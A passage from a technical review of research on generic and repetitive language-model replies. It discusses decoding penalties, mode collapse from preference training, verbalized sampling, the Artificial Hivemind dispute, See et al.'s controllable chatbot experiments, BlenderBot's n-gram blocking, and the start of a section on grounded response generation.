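| Film scripts | Penalty on early words | 1.74 | 0.066 |
| Film scripts | Reranking | 1.44 | 0.030 |

Both methods raised variety on both datasets. Reranking did best on Twitter and the penalty did best on film scripts, where the candidate lists were so dull that reranking had little to choose from. *Why are Sequence-to-Sequence Models So Dull?* (2018) reviews several later methods that tried to fix this by making the candidate lists more varied. The BLEU gains on Twitter call for some caution because the team selected test conversations partly for their interesting replies, which puts a dull system at a disadvantage.

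Crowdworkers also compared replies to 1,000 Twitter messages. They preferred reranking to beam search, but the average margin was only 0.11 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.14), and they had instructions to favor specific replies. Reranking's margin over an older system adapted from machine translation was much larger, at 0.29. The older system had a more varied vocabulary (distinct-2 of 0.351), so the crowdworkers were not judging by variety alone.

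Some of the new replies were apt. The standard model replied "I don't know" to "How much time do you have here?", while the model with the penalty replied "Not long enough. Sorry, sir." But the model with the penalty also replied "I'm the only one in the world" to "I'm losing my grip", which is less vague than the standard reply without being much more relevant.

### Why the most probable text loops

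In longer texts, searching for high-probability output leads to repetition as well as vagueness. Holtzman and colleagues showed that the probability of each word in human text jumps up and down, because writers keep adding things a reader could not have predicted, while the words that beam search picks stay highly probable throughout. With a beam of 64 or more, two of the larger GPT-2 models tended to stop right after the prompt, because adding nothing had become the most probable continuation.

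It is odd that language models get stuck repeating the same sentence, because people hardly ever do. *Learning to Break the Loop* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) reports that only 0.02% of sentences in a large collection of Wikipedia articles repeat the one before. To find out why models trained on such text repeat themselves, the researchers took 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random words. They fed each one repeatedly to a 750-million-parameter model and recorded the probability the model gave every word each time.

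When a sentence was repeated once, the model gave more than 90% of its words a higher probability than the first time. For example, "oranges" is more likely after "I love oranges. I love" than after "I love" alone. Each further repeat raised the probability again until it levelled off. The probability rose even for sequences of random words, but it rose faster for sentences that were probable to begin with. Greedy decoding and beam search pick such sentences, so they produce the text most prone to loop.

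Xu and colleagues then trained the model on artificially repetitive text to make each repeat less probable than the last. The model repeated itself much less, and its perplexity on human text didn't get worse. This supports their explanation, although it doesn't show why the model tends to copy in the first place.

The training data may be part of the cause. *Repetition In Repetition Out* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2023) found a strong correlation between repetition in the training data and looping in the output. Looping fell sharply when the researchers stopped the model from attending to some of the repeated words during training. Although repeated sentences are rare, people often repeat names and set phrases, so learning to copy earlier text is useful for a model, which may then copy too much.

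Sampling makes loops less likely and replies less vague. In the marathon example, sampling from the perfect model would give a specific reply 95 times in 100. With real models, the usual limits on sampling remove some of that variety. *Escaping Mode Collapse in LLM Generation via Geometric Regulation* argues that such word-level remedies are unreliable because the model's internal activations are already confined to a small region.

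### How preference training narrows the choice

Likelihood training at least aims to match the full range of human replies. Preference training aims for a high score instead, which can reduce variety in several ways.

People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to read. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias, and argue that it is a major reason why assistants keep giving the same few answers, a fault known as mode collapse. They tested the idea on HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and for overall helpfulness. The team selected 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. To measure how typical each answer was, they used its probability under a base model, meaning one that has had no training in following instructions or pleasing raters. They modelled the raters' verdict as

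$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log p_{\text{base}}(y \mid x) + \text{noise},$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's actual merit. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each give or take 0.07. Raters thus scored typical answers higher even when correctness was equal. Equal correctness doesn't guarantee equal merit, though, and some of the typical answers may have been clearer.

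The effect on training follows from a short calculation. Preference training maximises the reward minus the penalty for drift, which has a weight of $\beta$. The best solution multiplies the starting model's probability for each reply by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales the results to add up to one. Putting the biased reward into this solution and taking logarithms gives

$$\log p_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) = \gamma \log p_{\text{base}}(y \mid x) + \frac{1}{\beta}\, r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + c,$$

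where $\gamma$ stands for $1 + \alpha/\beta$ and the constant $c$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Among equally good replies, this raises each base probability to the power $\gamma$ and rescales the results.

Suppose three replies to the marathon runner are equally good, and the base model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, then $\gamma$ is 2 and the new probabilities are about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. If $\alpha$ is four times $\beta$, they are about 0.92, 0.07 and 0.01. Training changes the probabilities in the same way as lowering the temperature, but the change is built into the model. A slight preference for familiar replies can therefore leave one reply with nearly all the probability, even when the replies are equally good.

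Variety can also shrink when the ratings are unbiased. If every good reply earns a reward of 1 and every bad one earns 0, a model that always gives the same good reply gets the maximum reward, so it gains nothing by varying its replies. Pan, Hong and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Quality-Constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity*. They propose spreading probability as evenly as possible across replies while keeping average quality above a set level. They tested this method on four small open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Ordinary preference training reduced variety in most settings, and their method produced more variety than ordinary training in all of them.

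### How much variety is lost, and for what?

Zhang and colleagues asked Tulu, a 70-billion-parameter model, to continue poems at each stage of its training. They measured the variety of its replies with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Two embeddings that point the same way have a cosine similarity of 1, and unrelated ones have a similarity near 0. The variety score is one minus the average similarity between replies to the same prompt.

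The base model scored 45.4% on variety. The score fell to 20.8% after imitation training on model answers, and to 10.8% after preference training. Each stage roughly halved the score, but the larger drop in points came before any preference data was used, so typicality bias in that data can't explain it.

Imitation training doesn't always reduce variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models are more varied than the data they are supposed to match, and that further training on examples can bring variety closer to the target whether it starts too high or too low. The outcome depends on the model and the dataset. Raters' shared preference for conventional answers is harder to remove, because more ratings from people who share it don't cancel it out.

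In return, developers get better quality. Raters preferred InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 by a wide margin, and a narrower range of answers is sometimes an improvement. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* found that models more often produce efficient code, but also warns that they may fail to share diverse opinions. It may be possible to keep more of both quality and variety. Yang (2026), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, describes a system that switches word by word between a base model, which gives more varied output, and its trained counterpart, which gives better output. The system balanced the two qualities better than single models adjusted only through settings such as temperature.

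### Asking for several replies at once

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy called verbalized sampling, which needs no training. For example, the user asks for five jokes about coffee with the probability of each, then picks one, instead of asking for a single joke. They reason that a model asked for one joke will favor the most typical one, but a typical answer to a request for a range of jokes is already varied. When they asked Claude 4 Sonnet for US states in this way, the probabilities it gave were close to how often each state appears in a large collection of web text. Models asked directly for one state kept naming places like California and Texas.

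When asked to continue the story prompt "Without a goodbye", a model began three separate stories with a woman called Elara vanishing from her side of the bed. With verbalized sampling, it instead wrote about an email from an old friend, the death of the last star, and a DJ who collapses mid-song.

Across poems, stories and jokes, the method scored 1.6 to 2.1 times as high on variety as direct prompting. After preference training, Tulu kept about two-thirds of the base model's variety with this method, compared with less than a quarter under direct prompting. The simplest version of the method somewhat lowered quality, as judged by another language model, though less so in larger models. In those larger models, more elaborate versions, such as asking the model to think step by step first, improved quality.

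It is less clear that the probabilities matter. People rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | One at a time | Several at once | Several with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all the gain came from asking for several at once. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) also found that requesting probabilities did about as well as, or worse than, a plain request for all the answers. On simple questions with many valid answers, GPT-4o's coverage after 100 answers was 92.8% with the plain request and 87.2% with probabilities. A small Llama model's coverage was 92.4% with the plain request and 93.8% with probabilities.

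Zhang and colleagues also tried the method in conversation. They used transcripts in which one person tries to persuade another to donate to a charity, and had models play the person being asked. At each turn the model wrote several possible replies, and the system chose one at random, in some versions weighting the choice by the probabilities the model had stated. These conversations had higher distinct-n scores than those produced by direct prompting, and the donations were closer to those of real people. The replies were still harder to read than human ones. A chatbot using this method would also need to write several replies for every one it sends.

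### Do different models give the same replies?

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, studied repetition across conversations and models on a large scale. They collected 26,000 requests with no single right answer, such as a request for a motto or a metaphor, from real chatbot conversations. They had more than 70 models answer 100 of these requests 50 times each, and reported detailed results for 25 of the models. They used nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.9 and a temperature of 1, which leaves plenty of room for variation.

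In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair of models. Asked for a motto for a social media page about success, two Qwen models produced the same sentence word for word. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, the answers formed two main clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". With min-p sampling, which adjusts the cutoff for unlikely words according to how confident the model is, 61.2% of answer pairs still had a similarity above 0.8.

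Jiang and colleagues also found evidence of a possible cause. They had 25 people rate each answer in a set, then compared the ratings with reward models' scores. The scores matched the ratings less closely among answers that people thought were about equally good. If a reward model gives two equally good answers different scores, training will favor one for no good reason. But part of the weaker agreement is statistical, since correlations usually shrink when the items compared are nearly tied.

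Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reanalyzed some of the original answers and collected new ones from 15 models. They object mainly to the baseline Jiang and colleagues used, which was the similarity between answers to different requests (only 0.1 to 0.2). Any two sensible answers to the same request will be more similar than that, because they share a topic and probably a format.

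A stricter test compares answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief". Schaeffer and colleagues identified such pairs by grouping the embeddings and, separately, by having a language model label the main idea in each answer. Even these pairs had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8, compared with 61.2% in the original study. So some convergence remains, but much of the apparent sameness comes from answering the same question.

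They also dispute that the answers form two clusters. Of the new answers, 80.5% compared time to a river and 13.6% to a weaver, and many rarer comparisons also appeared. (Some answers offered more than one.) Of the original answers that Jiang and colleagues shared, 90.2% mentioned a river and only 3.3% mentioned weaving. This corrects the description, but answers that make the same comparison nine times out of ten are hardly more varied than answers in two clusters. Answers about time were also among the least varied across the 12 topics Schaeffer and colleagues tested, so they exaggerate the general problem.

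The river metaphor is ancient, and models that overuse it may be reflecting human habits. Neither study has a human comparison to show how often people would choose it. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one from crowdworkers, but gave up on the results because they suspected that most of the submissions came from language models.

The two teams also differ over remedies. Schaeffer and colleagues quote *Artificial Hivemind* as concluding that solutions are needed in training, although another version of the paper describes training as one component of a broader approach. That version also presents the 0.1 to 0.2 baseline only as a guide to the scale. Schaeffer and colleagues object that the failure of min-p sampling is weak evidence, since human ratings collected by the method's own developers show no gain in variety. They also tried five rewordings of the metaphor request. The most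 effective told the model it was a poet known for startling images. Within single models, this wording raised the spread of the embeddings, measured by how many directions they cover, from 17.4 to 28.9.

The number of distinct ideas rose much less, from 3.34 to 3.99, and that change could be due to chance. But the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that the labelling model could classify. So prompting can make answers more varied, but much of the gain may be in wording, and the team did not measure quality. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, which studied book reviews and code, found that simple changes to prompts were not enough. Pan and colleagues' results suggest that changing the training can also help, at least in small models.

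### Repetition over long conversations

In all of these experiments on metaphors and mottos, each request starts a new conversation. In a long conversation, the model's input also includes its own earlier replies, which can be another cause of repetition.

Yang found that fewer next words remain plausible as a reply gets longer. When random words replaced the part already written, the range of plausible words widened sharply, then shrank again as the model continued. This happened in base models and their trained counterparts, so preference training can't be the only cause.

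Two models can also become repetitive when they talk to each other. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025), Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues had base models from Mistral and Meta's Llama family take turns responding to each other. Of 50 conversations, 35 became repetitive within 25 turns, even with sampling. One conversation moved from train stations at night to coffee shops, and then to a long list of sentences beginning "I like to go to the local". This is a harsher test than ordinary chat, because base models aren't trained for conversation and no person was there to change the subject.

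In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) took 150 real conversations and had GPT-5.2 write a reply at each turn after reading the earlier exchanges. Another model judged that the new reply relied too heavily on the assistant's previous ones in 104 of 729 turns (14.3%), and at least once in 59 of the 150 conversations (39.3%). The team reviewed only some of these cases by hand.

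Most often, the model stuck to the content or style of an earlier reply after the user asked for something else. In an example from a smaller model, a user asked for a reflection on a piece of code and got another version of the code. Models also carried over false facts and programming errors from earlier turns. The same tendency might explain why a bot keeps responding in the same way, such as offering the same kind of sympathy at every turn, though the study did not examine that.

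To check whether the length of conversations was confusing the model, Huang and colleagues replaced the assistant's earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length. They reran the 96 cases in the three most common categories, and the problem disappeared in every one. In one new reply, GPT-5.2 apologized for the filler as if it had written it: "something clearly went wrong in my earlier replies". This suggests that the content of the earlier replies caused the problem, rather than their length. The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because a model can't repeat a false fact that has been removed, and because the team reran only turns that had already gone wrong, some of which might have come out better on a second try anyway.

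A practical remedy is to shorten the conversation history. When Huang and colleagues replaced each earlier assistant reply with a one-sentence summary, the new replies were often as good as those written with the full history, or better. They were also about 25% shorter, partly because the models repeated less earlier material. Deleting the whole history made replies much worse. Only about a third of the users' later messages made sense by themselves. One user, for example, had asked for references and then wrote only that the second one wasn't working.

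## What happens when repetition and specificity are set directly?

Summarising a bot's earlier replies reduces repetition indirectly. A developer can also set the amount of repetition directly, along with other properties that software can count. *What makes a good conversation?* (See et al., 2019) did this for four properties of small talk: repetition, specificity, relatedness to the user's last message, and how often the bot asks questions. In the study, people talked to 28 versions of one chatbot.

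The chatbot was a small sequence-to-sequence network trained on 2.5 million Twitter exchanges and then on PersonaChat, a collection of about 9,000 conversations. In each conversation, two crowdworkers get to know each other while playing characters described in a few sentences, such as "I'm left handed". The bot chose its replies by beam search, keeping 20 partial replies at each step. Without any controls, it replied to a law student with "That sounds like a lot of fun!" In this uncontrolled version, 47% of the word pairs in the bot's replies had already appeared in its earlier ones.

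### Training with a label

To control questions with a control token, software first notes which training replies contain a question mark. It then sorts the replies into eleven equal groups, numbered 0 to 10, so that seven in ten replies contain a question in group 7, two in ten in group 2, and so on. The chatbot trains on each reply together with its group number $z$, minimising

$$-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid x, z, y_{<t}).$$

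This is ordinary likelihood training with one extra input. The network learns to represent $z$ as a list of ten numbers, which it receives before every word. Because $z$ helps predict the reply, the model learns to ask questions at the matching rate. A developer can set $z$ to 7 for a whole conversation and expect questions in about 70% of the replies, while the model chooses when to ask them.

The specificity labels are based on word rarity. If a word $w$ occurs in $c_w$ of the $R$ training replies, its rarity is $\log(R/c_w)$, rescaled so that the most common word gets 0 and the rarest gets 1. A reply's specificity is the average rarity of its words. The software sorts the replies by specificity into ten groups of equal size, and training continues as before. Labels for safe and unsafe replies would work the same way.

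### Changing the score of each word

Weighted decoding leaves the trained model alone. As beam search extends a partial reply, it gives each candidate word $w$ the score

$$\text{score}(y_{<t}) + \log p(w \mid x, y_{<t}) + \sum_i \lambda_i f_i(w).$$

The first term is the score of the reply so far, and the second measures how likely the next word is under the model. Each $f_i$ measures a feature of the word, such as its rarity, and the developer chooses the weight $\lambda_i$. This method is cruder than subtracting a reply's general likelihood because it scores one word at a time.

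Suppose the bot has written "Did you get any" to the marathon runner. Three candidates for the next word are "rest", "blisters" and "isotherms", with invented log-probabilities of −1, −3 and −5.5 and rarities of 0.1, 0.7 and 1. With no weight on rarity, the bot picks "rest". With a weight of 4, the scores become −0.6, −0.2 and −1.5, so it picks "blisters". With a weight of 10, they become 0, 4 and 4.5, so it picks "isotherms", which is irrelevant.

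The real chatbot behaved much like this. At a weight of 3, it still told the law student that studying law sounded like a lot of fun, but added "How long have you been studying?" At 7, it claimed to have majored in "practising my spiritual full time philosophy test", and at 10 it produced scraps of several languages. With the control token near its highest setting, the chatbot replied "That sounds like a rewarding career!", which makes sense but is only a little more specific than the original reply.

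### Matching the method to the property

Weighted decoding suits rarity because each word can be scored without seeing the rest of the reply, but whether a reply asks a question depends on the whole reply. When See and colleagues tried to control questions by weighting words like "how" and "what", a penalty also discouraged statements such as "I'm learning how to knit", and a bonus could produce "Who? When? How?" Control tokens avoided both problems and could vary the share of replies containing a question from 1.4% to 97.7%.

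Relatedness depends on the user's message as well as the reply, and the model barely learned to control it with control tokens. Weighted decoding could make replies more related by favoring words whose embeddings were similar to the message's embedding. When asked whether it often went for coffee, the bot replied "I do, when I am not playing the piano" without any control, and "I do, usually at starbucks" with a weight of 5.

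Control tokens couldn't teach the bot to avoid repetition, so the team again used weighted decoding. They penalized any candidate word that would complete a word pair the bot had used in an earlier reply. They added similar penalties for repetition within a reply and for echoing the user.

These penalties interfered with the question control. Many questions begin with "do you" or "what is", so a bot that avoided repeating word pairs soon had few ways left to start a question. At the setting that should have put a question in every reply, only 79.7% of replies had one. The team then applied the penalty only when ranking finished candidates, which raised the share to 99.5%. But the share of word pairs reused from earlier replies also rose, from 1.3% to 7.6%.

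### What the raters preferred

More than 100 crowdworkers tested each of the 28 versions, for a total of at least 2,800 conversations, and others chatted with a person for comparison. After six turns, the crowdworkers answered eight questions. Two were about overall quality: how much they enjoyed talking to their partner (engagingness) and whether they thought it was a person or a bot (humanness). The other six covered repetition, interest, making sense, fluency, listening and curiosity. Most of the scales ran from 1 to 4.

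The scores below are adjusted for how strict or lenient each rater was. Each has a standard deviation of about 0.1, so a gap of 0.2 between two versions could be due to chance.

| Weight on repeated word pairs | Pairs reused from earlier replies | Engagingness | Humanness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 2.29 | 1.71 |
| −0.5 | 19.7% | 2.54 | 2.13 |
| −1.25 | 4.6% | 2.82 | 2.27 |
| −3.5 | 0.8% | 2.93 | 2.43 |
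| Total ban | 0% | 2.87 | 2.32 |
| Human partner | 4.7% | 3.04 | 3.35 |

Most of the benefit came from reducing repetition to the human level. Reducing it further may have helped slightly, but a total ban was no better than a strong penalty. The remaining tests started from a version that combined the −3.5 penalty with a ban on reusing content words, so it could use a word such as "marathon" only once in a conversation. This version scored 2.82 on engagingness, so the extra ban did not visibly increase enjoyment.

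The team then changed how strongly decoding favored rare words.

| Weight on rarity | Average rarity | Engagingness | Interest | Fluency | Making sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.11 | 2.41 | 2.35 | 3.19 | 3.28 |
| −4 | 0.15 | 2.76 | 2.62 | 3.37 | 3.52 |
| 0 | 0.18 | 2.82 | 2.84 | 3.53 | 3.58 |
| 4 | 0.21 | 2.96 | 2.94 | 3.45 | 3.54 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 2.91 | 2.93 | 3.34 | 3.41 |
| 8 | 0.40 | 2.39 | 2.49 | 2.54 | 2.87 |

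Engagingness peaked at a weight of 4, where the bot's words were about as rare as those in the human conversations. Beyond that, the replies made less sense, and at 8 every score fell sharply. Fluency was highest with no weight, and even exceeded the human partners' score of 3.36, so stock phrases can sound more natural than what people write.

The gain in interest at a weight of 4 is only 0.1. To check this gain, the team showed other crowdworkers pairs of finished conversations and asked which bot was more interesting. They chose the adjusted bot over the starting version 75.5% of the time at a weight of 4 and 84.1% of the time at a weight of 6. People probably notice differences side by side that they miss when they rate one conversation alone. The bot with a weight of 6 was preferred more often but had lower scores for fluency and sense, so a developer who tuned only for interest would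 set the weight too high.

Control tokens for specificity gave a much less clear result. Engagingness scores were 2.93, 2.74, 2.80, 2.91 and 2.78, from the most generic setting tested to the most specific. One reason may be that the tokens also changed how often the bot asked questions, from 49% of replies at the generic end to 8.5% at the specific end. Questions tend to use common words, so a model that learns to use rare words may also learn to ask fewer questions. The effect of specificity therefore can't be isolated from these scores.

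Questions themselves had a modest effect.

| Control token | Replies with a question | Engagingness | Listening | Humanness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 2.84 | 3.10 | 2.46 |
| 1 | 17.3% | 2.88 | 3.14 | 2.46 |
| 4 | 48.9% | 2.88 | 3.24 | 2.40 |
| 7 | 65.7% | 2.99 | 3.11 | 2.35 |
| 10 | 79.7% | 2.87 | 2.94 | 2.35 |
| 10, with the looser penalty | 99.5% | 2.74 | 3.00 | 2.19 |

People enjoyed the bot most when about two-thirds of its replies contained a question, but thought it listened best when about half did. In the human conversations, 28.8% of replies contained one. Even when the bot asked a question in nearly every reply, only 11.9% of the crowdworkers said it asked too much. The task in PersonaChat is to get to know each other, though, and a friend might tire of the questions sooner.

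Controlling relatedness worked less well than the researchers had hoped. After reading 100 replies themselves, they judged that a weight of 5 made the bot less likely to ignore the user. But crowdworkers rated that version 3.13 for listening, compared with 3.21 at a weight of zero, and its score for making sense fell from 3.70 to 3.41. At a weight of 13, engagingness fell to 2.06, lower than for the bot with no controls. The team suspects that crowdworkers mind slightly odd replies more than the researchers do, and mind vague ones less.

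In the relatedness tests, the team banned word pairs that were repeated within a reply or copied from the user, to stop the bot from parroting. With these bans and no weight on relatedness, the bot scored 2.97 on engagingness, about the same as the best versions with extra questions (2.99) or rarer words (2.96). Its humanness score of 2.62 was the highest of any version. The team noticed this only after building the other controls on a less strict baseline, and never tested whether questions or rare words would still help with the stricter bans. The study is therefore strong evidence for controlling repetition but weaker evidence for the other controls.

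### Enjoyable but not human

The version that asked questions in two-thirds of its replies scored within 0.05 points of human partners on engagingness but one point below them on humanness. It closed 93% of the gap between the uncontrolled bot and people on engagingness and 39% on humanness.

See offers two explanations. A bot can give itself away through a logical slip or an odd phrase and still be pleasant to talk to. One crowdworker rated a conversation three out of four for enjoyment but was certain the partner was a bot. The human score for engagingness may also be too low, because crowdworkers paid to play an invented character are probably duller than people who chat for fun.

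As the bot was set to ask more questions, its humanness score fell from 2.46 to 2.19, while its engagingness score rose at first. People may enjoy being asked more questions about themselves than another person would ask. If so, a developer has to choose whether to aim for humanness or engagingness.

The bot's raw engagingness score matched that of a 2018 chatbot contest's winner, which had trained on about twelve times as much text. The contest used the same question, but See considers the comparison only rough. Finding good settings took long hours of manual tuning, which See likens to a computer game in which the player moves a runner by controlling each leg muscle separately.

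### Blunter rules in BlenderBot

Roller and colleagues, who developed BlenderBot, used two simple rules instead of adjustable weights, one of which was n-gram blocking. *Importance of Search and Evaluation Strategies in Neural Dialogue Modeling* (2018) describes the standard version, in which beam search discards any partial reply that contains the same run of $n$ words twice. This amounts to weighted decoding with an infinite penalty for repetition. Roller and colleagues blocked any run of three words that had already appeared in the reply or in an earlier turn by either speaker.

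People preferred BlenderBot's conversations with both kinds of blocking to those with none by 59% to 41%. They preferred blocking only within replies to no blocking by 54% to 46%, and blocking only text from earlier turns made no difference. With about 140 comparisons for each pair, none of these results is statistically significant. They are compatible with See and colleagues' large gains, since their uncontrolled bot was probably far more repetitive. Roller and colleagues call blocking a "band-aid". If a user mentions having a dog, BlenderBot tends to say that it has a dog too and also loves walking it, and blocking can miss this kind of repetition because the reply may not reuse three words in a row.

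The other rule was a minimum length of 20 tokens, which prevents a reply from ending at "That's nice." Compared with no minimum, a minimum of 40 won by 82% to 18%, about as well as a minimum of 20 did, while a minimum of 10 won by only 68% to 32%. The team also trained a classifier to predict the length of a person's next reply and set the minimum to match. The better of its two versions won by 81% to 19%, so the classifier brought no benefit over a fixed minimum of 20.

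With the minimum-length rule, BlenderBot's replies averaged 21.3 tokens instead of 9.5, compared with 18.0 for people talking to each other. Users also wrote more to the wordier bot, averaging 16.3 tokens per message instead of 11.3, perhaps because they were more interested or perhaps just because they matched its length. Against Google's Meena, the same BlenderBot network tied 50–50 on engagingness without the rule and won 75–25 with it.

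However, longer replies weren't always more specific. In 100 conversations with crowdworkers, BlenderBot used "do you have" 110 times and "lot of fun" 39 times, compared with 6 and 0 times in the same number of human messages. Raters saw one short conversation at a time, so they had little chance to notice the repetition.

### Penalties in current models

Open models still use a form of weighted decoding called the presence penalty, which subtracts a fixed amount from the score of any token that has already appeared. Alibaba's Qwen team used a penalty of 1.5 when testing its small Qwen3.5 2B model. That divides a repeated token's odds relative to a new token by about 4.5. The team combined the penalty with sampling, which See and colleagues had not tried. Doubleword, which hosts a much larger Qwen model, sets the same value by default to prevent endless repetition, but warns that higher values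 can make the model mix languages and perform slightly worse. See and colleagues' bot also mixed languages when the weight on rare words was too high.

A penalty on single tokens works badly for phrases that a model overuses across many conversations. Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) point out in *Antislop* that if a model writes "catatonic" as "cat" plus "atonic", banning the first token also bans every other word that starts with "cat". Once a whole unwanted phrase has appeared, their sampler goes back to the phrase's first token, makes that token less likely and draws again. If the model picks the same token again, the phrase stays, so the model can still write "tapestry" when asked for an essay about tapestries.

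On creative writing by a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, the sampler removed all 8,000 listed patterns and slightly improved quality, as judged by GPT-5. Simple token bans on the same list lowered quality to 28 out of 100. However, the sampler's going back and redrawing cut generation speed by 69% to 96%.

### Asking in words

Users of current assistants mostly control replies by asking for what they want. For length, this works well enough that *Interpreting and Controlling Model Behavior via Constitutions for Atomic Concept Edits* (2026) lists word counts, ranges and upper limits among its recommended strategies. BlenderBot needed a rule to lengthen its replies, but the usual aim now is to shorten them, because later models often write too much.

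In *More than Chit-Chat* (2024), Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati told GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and Llama 2 to be a friendly companion who makes small talk. On a scale from 1 (very concise) to 5 (very wordy), the models' replies averaged 4.55 and the human partners' 1.23. The models were also far more specific than people, who tend to keep small talk general. Both differences grew as the conversations went on. So even fluent replies can be too specific for small talk.

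These models are old, but developers are still working on wordiness. *Say Less, Mean Better* (2026) describes a decoding method that stops a reply once it is structurally complete. The method cut token counts by 47.6% across three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. A reply can look complete and still leave out something the user asked for, so a rule that favors short replies has much the same weakness as one that favors long replies.

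Models asked to change one property of a text often change others too. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) had models rewrite texts to change their length, reading difficulty, formality or variety of vocabulary, and measured all four before and after on scales from 0 to 1. They then divided the unrequested change by the total change. Suppose a user asks only for a text that is harder to read, and the model makes it 0.3 harder but also 0.3 more formal. The total change is $\sqrt{0.3^2+0.3^2}$, or about 0.42, so the ratio is 0.71. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, the best model in the main comparison, had a median ratio of 0.72.

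Rewording the instructions did little to reduce these side effects. Reinforcement learning made a small Llama model much better at hitting the requested levels of difficulty and formality, but did not eliminate the side effects. The task was rewriting rather than chat, so the figures may not carry over. Still, See and colleagues' specificity tokens had a similar problem, since they also changed how often the bot asked questions.

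Other instructions can also affect whether assistants ask questions. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tested whether assistants ask clarifying questions. Twelve older models scored under 10%, while four of the newest at the time, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, scored between 62% and 81%. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 67%, but its score dropped after almost any addition to the request, even a word limit. Other models didn't show this sensitivity. Clarifying questions also serve a different purpose from the sociable ones in PersonaChat, so the best rate for small talk is weak evidence of the best rate for an assistant.

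Repetition is the hardest of the four properties to control by asking, because much of it is now in the conversational moves rather than the words, where n-gram blocking can't catch it. In *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue*, Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) studied ten moves that people use to comfort someone, such as giving advice, asking a question or validating a feeling, and measured how often a move used in one reply came back in the next. The figure was 27% for people and between 50% and 56% for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2.

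The team then tried instructions on Qwen3 4B, a small open model. When told only to be empathetic, it reused 57% of its moves. Describing the ten moves and asking the model to vary them lowered this to 52%, which could be chance. Listing the moves in each earlier reply and asking for unused ones lowered it to 40%, with little change in a judge model's empathy ratings. But people wrote the earlier replies in these tests, so it isn't clear that the model would keep varying its moves when the earlier replies are its own.

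## Do supplied facts make replies more informative?

A bonus for rare words changes a chatbot's wording but gives it no new information. Suppose a user writes, "I'm running the Boston Marathon in April. Any tips on the course?" Here are four sample replies.

| What the model gets | Sample reply |
|---|---|
| The message alone | "Good luck! I'm sure you'll do great." |
| The message and a push to be specific | "Watch out for the steep bridge at mile 12." |
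| The message and an article about the race | "It's a very old race." |
| The message, the article and the phrase "Heartbreak Hill" | "Save some energy for Heartbreak Hill, just after mile 20." |

The bridge is made up. A model with little information about the course can still produce text that sounds like such advice. If it gives the right mile for the big hill a probability of 20% and spreads the rest over wrong ones, it will be wrong four times in five when it names a mile. A vaguer reply, such as "save some energy for the second half", avoids this risk. *A Controllable Model of Grounded Response Generation* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2020) shows the same problem with a question about where a new faculty member called Sam had studied. After the words "Sam just graduated from University of", a model without facts gave about equal probabilities to several well-known American states.

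Grounding gives the model the right answer but doesn't indicate which of an article's dozens of facts to mention. Most of them have nothing to do with the message. The reply about a very old race is accurate but doesn't help the runner. Wu and colleagues therefore supply the facts along with a few words that indicate which ones to use.

### Pointing to the right fact

Their model takes as input the conversation, one or more control phrases, and the sentences from a web page that contain those phrases. A control phrase is a word or short phrase, such as "Heartbreak Hill", that the reply should be about. In a writing aid, the user could type the phrase and let the model write the rest of the message.

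In the experiment, software supplied phrases in place of a user. It searched for runs of up to five words that appeared both on the web page and in the reply a Reddit user had written. It then dropped common phrases and any that had already come up in the conversation. Crowdworkers rated how central these phrases were to the replies, and the median rating was 4.33 on a scale from 1 to 6, where 4 was neutral. The phrases are therefore a rough substitute for what a user would type.

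A fully automatic chatbot has to predict the phrases, and the team tried two ways to do this. The simpler one finds the 50 sentences on the page that share the most informative words with the conversation, and takes their two most frequent noun phrases. The other uses a question-answering model, which treats the conversation as the question and looks for answers on the page.

All this material goes into one long input, in which a transformer normally lets each word draw on every earlier word. Many of those links are noise, because the phrases and sentences come from different parts of a page. Inductive attention removes them by rule. Suppose the phrases are "Heartbreak Hill" and "water stations", and the page has one sentence about each. The words "Heartbreak Hill" can draw on the sentence about the hill but not on the one about water. The two phrases can't draw on each other, and neither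 can the two sentences. The reply can still draw on everything. In symbols, the link from word $a$ to word $b$ is

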